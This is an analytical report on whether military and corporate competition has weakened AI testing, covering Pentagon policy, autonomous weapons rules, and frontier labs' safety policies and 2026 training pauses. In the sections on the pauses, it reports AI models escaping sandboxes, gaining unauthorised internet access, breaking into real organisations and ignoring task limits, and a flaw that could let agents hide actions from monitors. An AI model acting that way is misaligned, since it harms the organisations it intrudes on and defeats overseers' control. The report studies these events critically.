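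The best evidence on AI specifically comes from another GAO audit, published on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, which call for verification and real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anybody would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

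Most of the ten teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also small, and a single survey can't show whether practice was getting worse. Staffing is better evidence. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach the guidelines to project staff, but by February 2026 it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest.

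### "Speed wins"

Hegseth's instructions on AI link testing to competition more directly than the staff cuts do. In a strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The strategy also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had tried to get people to stop using.

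The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring rules, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they delay experiments and fielding. It tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's AI office must rank projects by speed and impact and report each month on how fast the leading ones are deployed, but Hegseth did not ask for a monthly figure on failures.

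He also wants troops to have commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. That leaves at most a month to test the released version in military conditions, although the department could start earlier if a company gave it access before the launch. Much of the use will be office work by the department's three million staff, where a mistake usually does little harm. But one of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for tasks where a mistake could kill people, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

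Some blockers can be removed without cutting any tests. A team might wait four months for a laboratory, a radio frequency and three signatures, then spend two weeks testing. Eliminating the wait would speed up fielding by months and lose no information. But the strategy doesn't distinguish waiting from testing, and an official whose ranking depends on speed has a reason to cut both.

Hegseth took a similar approach to defences against drones in a memo dated 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed, and officials can give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must send a signed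 explanation to a joint task force.

Most of that looks sensible, since the army doesn't need to repeat a test that the navy has already run on a jammer. In the department's own announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials said that the memo does not authorise compromises on safety. The weak point is probably the paperwork for refusals, which makes refusing a system more trouble than approving it, at least for an official who has doubts but no test result to support them.

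### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The American rules on autonomous weapons are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, requires the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed AI down with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

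A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could compress testing and lead to friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy who understood the flaws of a hastily fielded weapon might trick it into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then expel American forces. If he is right, competition gives a state a reason to test more thoroughly, because its rivals are looking for the faults that it missed.

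The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that recounts reporting by The Washington Post. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text, which requires reliability "under realistic conditions", still seems to apply. Gallego's fear may prove correct, but there is no revised rule to judge yet. If the department waives the directive's review for a weapon, it must now tell Congress within 30 days and explain why, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

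At the UN talks in September, the United States and Russia had the words "predictably" and "reliably" deleted from a draft requirement on how autonomous weapons should operate, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. A state would have needed tests to show that its weapons met that standard. Deleting the words doesn't cancel any American test, but it removes one way for other countries to ask for the results.

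Trump's memorandum also orders more testing. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies and asks for plans for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Standard methods would help, given RAND's verdict in 2019. But a test range takes years to build, and there is pressure to field new systems now.

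### Failures in trials

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an American drone boat had stalled during a navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error. The Pentagon suspended a contract with one of the software suppliers.

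The Wall Street Journal described another navy exercise, held off California in May 2025, in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software rejected commands and shut down. Sailors warned afterwards of a risk to life. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

Anduril has a point, since trials are meant to find faults before a system is used in war, and a programme that never reported a failure would be more suspicious than one that did. The boats that shut down did so because of a fail-safe, which is better than continuing without instructions. But the accidents show that parts of the technology were still immature two years after the Pentagon launched Replicator, its plan to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. They would be evidence of a race to the bottom if the navy had deployed the same boats despite the failures.

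As far as anyone has reported, military competition has not cut the testing of AI systems. Replicator, the American autonomous weapons programme with the clearest link to China and a hard deadline, was a good test of Scharre's prediction that competition would do so. The Pentagon did not meet the programme's target by the deadline, at least partly because some of the weapons didn't work well enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems had turned out to be unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make.

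### China, Russia and Ukraine

A race to the bottom needs at least two participants, but there is far less evidence about America's rivals than about the United States. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, thought Russia and China were likely to field AI systems "that have undergone less rigorous" testing than American ones. Scharre agrees that both countries care less about safety. But the commission was an American body making a forecast about adversaries, and it didn't support the forecast with test records, which neither country publishes.

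Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed articles in Chinese defence journals and found experts complaining of poor data and inadequate testing, among other problems. These complaints might mean that China tests less than the United States, or that Chinese officers are about as dissatisfied with their military's testing as RAND was with the Pentagon's. China has not fought a war since 1979, so its armed forces have little combat experience to make up for whatever their tests miss.

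Russia has provided at least one detailed case, the Uran-9, a small remotely operated tank that it tried out in Syria in 2018. Russian military researchers later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The radio link worked over a few hundred metres instead of several kilometres. A test range with a few buildings would have revealed these faults. The Uran-9 wasn't autonomous, and Russia was under no pressure from a rival's robot tank, so the case resembles that of the V-22 more than it does a race.

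In Ukraine, facing a rival has clearly shortened testing. A country under attack can't spend a year on trials, for the reasons in the earlier calculation about testing a drone when war is likely. Since July 2025, Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency, has invited foreign companies to send weapons for use at the front. The companies train the soldiers online and get reports on how their products performed, so the troops are in effect doing the operational testing in combat. But this is evidence only about wartime, when armed forces have always rushed equipment to the front.

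### The case for fielding sooner

Those who want to speed up approvals argue that delay kills people too. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and another such attack could happen while a working defence against drones awaits approval. Officials may face an inquiry for approving a faulty weapon, but nobody investigates the deaths that a weapon might have prevented if it had arrived sooner. Hegseth made the same case for weapons in general in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

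This argument is strong for defences already known to work but much weaker for untested weapons, because a faulty weapon adds to operational risk. The V-22's managers accepted more acquisition risk, and 19 Marines died when one of the aircraft crashed.

A related argument is that using a weapon is the best way to test it, because a test range can't reproduce a clever enemy who changes tactics every fortnight. Owen West and Max Strasiser run Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and promised not to declare any system ready "on paper".

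Field use is good at revealing common faults, such as a drone that often misses, but much worse at revealing rare and terrible ones, such as a drone that occasionally attacks its own side. If a drone did this on 1 mission in 100, the chance of flying 300 missions without seeing it would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300), so 300 clean missions are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 clean missions.

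A test range would also struggle to reach 3,000 missions, and a war gets there sooner. But each time engineers update the software, part of that record no longer applies to the drone in use. If an army flies 300 missions a month and replaces the model every month, no version flies more than 300. Frequent updates fix common faults quickly, which is why they work so well against jamming, but they leave the army permanently unsure about rare faults. Testers could partly solve this by rerunning old missions in simulation whenever the software changes, and the January strategy includes a project to speed up simulation.

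It also matters who does the testing. A joint task force for autonomous warfare may handle operational testing, training and deployment together, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the troops learn of problems quickly, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to field drones. Congress set up the independent office in 1983 because it didn't trust that arrangement. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress. None of the milestones listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is for testing.

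Soldiers are also a check on bad weapons, because they don't want to depend on them. Scharre notes that armed forces usually demand tougher equipment than civilians do, even when it is heavier or harder to use. The Wall Street Journal reported that one Ukrainian service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Soldiers can surely reject weapons in peacetime too, if they can do so during a war. But they can only reject a weapon for faults they have noticed, so this check is also better at catching common faults than rare ones.

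Some recent rules are also stricter than the talk of speed would suggest, which is evidence that the Pentagon has not given up on testing AI. In September 2026 it began requiring programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and to review and security-test it as rigorously as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any change the AI makes to safety-critical functions.

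### Competition, cost-cutting and ideology

Hegseth seems to have cut the test office mainly to save money. In his order, he promised savings of $300 million a year and described some of the office's work as redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon has told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind the order. Hegseth also mentioned getting the best systems to the troops quickly, which could be a reference to rivals, but the order came seven months before the AI strategy and applied to every kind of weapon.

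The pattern of the cuts doesn't suggest that competition with China caused them either. Most American planners would say that competition is fiercest in space, in cyberspace and at sea, yet those three areas kept the largest shares of their posts. Land warfare, where a war with China is least likely, lost almost three-quarters. These figures can be read at least as easily as a sign that rivalry protects testing, though the numbers are small and the office may just have rebuilt first where it was short of experts.

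Ideology explains part of the January strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy attacks diversity programmes and suppliers' limits on military use. In his memorandum, Trump also complains about previous administrations' bureaucracy, though he cites competitors too. Officials with these views would probably have loosened the rules on AI even without military competition from China. These views may also help explain the seven empty posts in the responsible AI division, though the Pentagon was already short of such staff before Trump returned to office.

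Officials do cite competition as the reason for demanding speed. The January strategy calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and the targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites adversaries' progress in AI. Yet the strategy never names China or any other country, and it says the United States is already ahead. Its most specific deadline, the 30 days for new models, depends on when American companies release them. The strategy also says the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" fuels the race. If OpenAI and Google released a model every two years instead of every few months, the Pentagon would have far fewer untested models to rush into service, regardless of what China did.

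Competition may still matter as an excuse for skipping tests. A deputy who wants to skip one to meet a budget deadline can now say that the country is in a race, and a colleague who objects has to argue against the defence secretary. The V-22's managers skipped the tests without this excuse, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell how much difference the excuse made.

Determining whether military competition has cut the testing of autonomous weapons would require a comparison of the tests planned with the tests done, like the one investigators had for the V-22. The test office's unclassified annual reports used to give outsiders some of this information for major weapons. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the test office's website by 31 July 2026.

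## Whether companies racing to be first have cut safety work

At least one company in the race to build transformative AI first has openly given its competitors as the reason for weakening a safety rule, unlike the Pentagon with its test office. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version dropped the commitment in earlier versions not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

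### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for dropping the pledge. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. But the policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge because of what it expected its competitors to do, much as a state may arm against a weapon that its rival doesn't have yet.

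The commitments that replaced the pledge depend on where competitors stand:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
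| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if automated research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold one. Since July, the policy has excluded AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes.

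The promise in the first row therefore takes effect late, and it lapses when a competitor gets close, which could happen within months if leads stay as short as they have been. The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues also does only as much safety work as its lead allows, but Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

The table doesn't cover competitors who are both close behind and careless, the case that most worries theorists of AI races. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments don't require a pause.

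People disagree about how much this change gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the new policy by one of its authors at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its rules and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Critics replied that the old text had said plainly when the company would pause, so making that promise conditional was a massive change.

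The old pledge also created a bad incentive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the new policy is that a company that has to pause when its models reach a threshold has a reason not to say so. The new policy requires regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review, and it keeps the existing protections against people using the models to make biological weapons. Competition clearly weakened a promise about future conduct, but there is no sign that Anthropic did less safety work as a result.

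### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The revision allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

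The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would know if OpenAI had used the clause. The judgement about overall risk is a weaker condition, because a company losing customers to a careless competitor would have a commercial interest in the answer. If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules, though a promise to stay more protective than the careless company would limit how much they could loosen them.

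The same revision may have reduced testing directly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI no longer required testing for the risk of political disinformation. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. These reports are directly relevant but don't settle the question, because a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one, particularly when the company now relies more on automated tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the tests it planned with the tests it ran, as investigators could for the V-22.

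### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies still put safety ahead of speed is that two of them stopped some of their work in 2026, OpenAI twice. In August, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). This pause lasted just over two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

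On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and they found several, some through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

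The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In February the company had dropped its pledge to pause, but it still paused in the summer.

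OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's one all followed incidents involving the company's own models. Most of the direct harm fell on others, such as Hugging Face, but the incidents also hurt the developers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take their business elsewhere. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is also a poor product. The companies therefore had selfish reasons to pause, as an army does when its drones attack its own side.

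This is good evidence that developers respond to risks to themselves, but it doesn't show how they would treat a risk shared by everyone. An incident can also change a company's estimate of the larger danger, so concern for others may have played a part. A company that stopped because of a competitor's accident, or because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an accident, would be a more informative case.

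The pauses also set back progress less than a pause near the threshold might. OpenAI's two pauses totalled about 26 days. Algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so the company could have made up for the lost days with about 7 per cent more computing power. That figure is probably too high, because not all work stopped. But if automated research made progress ten times as fast, a competitor that kept working through a 26-day pause would gain an advantage equivalent to having almost twice the computing power. A company willing to pause in 2026 might not be willing to pause under those conditions.

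### Self-reported evidence and safety spending

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Their embarrassing admissions are more credible than their statements about whether the problem is solved, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an escape. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review at OpenAI had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

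Companies also choose what to announce. They can publicize a pause to look responsible, but a dropped test becomes public only if something goes wrong or an employee talks. The public record would therefore contain more pauses than cuts to safety work even if cuts were more common.

Safety spending would be a useful check, but no leading laboratory seems to publish a regular figure for it. One might have expected a figure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Companies normally report research and development as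 a single cost, which would combine safety research with all other research.

Even a separate figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret. If a company raised its safety budget from $500 million to $800 million while its total spending rose from $10 billion to $20 billion, safety spending would grow by 60 per cent but fall from 5 to 4 per cent of the total. If the danger grows with the power of the models, that smaller share could amount to a cut in practice. The company would also have to decide what counts as safety spending, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

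Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But a prospectus is meant to list whatever might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has skipped any evaluations.

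### Calls to slow down together

If competition keeps companies from being more careful, they should be more willing to slow down together than alone. Employees of AI companies called for a joint slowdown in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely, and cited early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face.

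Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators about as much access as their own employees have. The industry would then coordinate its pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. He also asked for antitrust waivers, since an agreement between competitors to develop more slowly could look a lot like a cartel.

The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,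 and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay may be an exception to the pattern of companies stopping only after an incident, though the main evidence for it is Zuckerberg's own statement.

Companies give up little by agreeing to this. Evaluators with employee-like access could make it much harder to hide a skipped test, but admitting them needn't slow a company down. Companies would give up more by slowing down, and Anthropic hasn't offered to do that alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, finds that Anthropic commits to admitting the evaluators but considers the other measures worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. He also takes Anthropic to be telling investors that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement,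 meaning AI that builds better AI.

These positions are consistent, and they are what a company in a trust dilemma would say. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same things, expecting that no agreement would ever test them. An agreement with inspections would distinguish the two, provided a company could join it and still had a chance to cheat. As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced such an agreement.

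### Washington and Beijing

An industry agreement would probably need government support, and American companies would have a reason to break one that left out China. Donald Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

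In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the White House) and the "AI Dialogue" (the Chinese State Council). The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

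The clearest result so far concerns weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a much weaker version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would allow a general to order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control".

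Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The agreement might therefore restrain the use of autonomous weapons, but it does not restrain the race to be first. Sharing test methods could help with the race, since a Chinese laboratory that catches a dangerous fault protects Americans too. The incident channel is less useful for enforcing a limit, because each government reports on itself. A government might admit to an accident that had already spread abroad, but it would probably not report a secret project that was close to the threshold.

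The United States has mainly tried to slow China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. If he is right, American companies may have a longer lead than they think, and more time to spend on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But they would also have to worry about falling behind one another, and Trump has treated safety rules as a threat to the lead.
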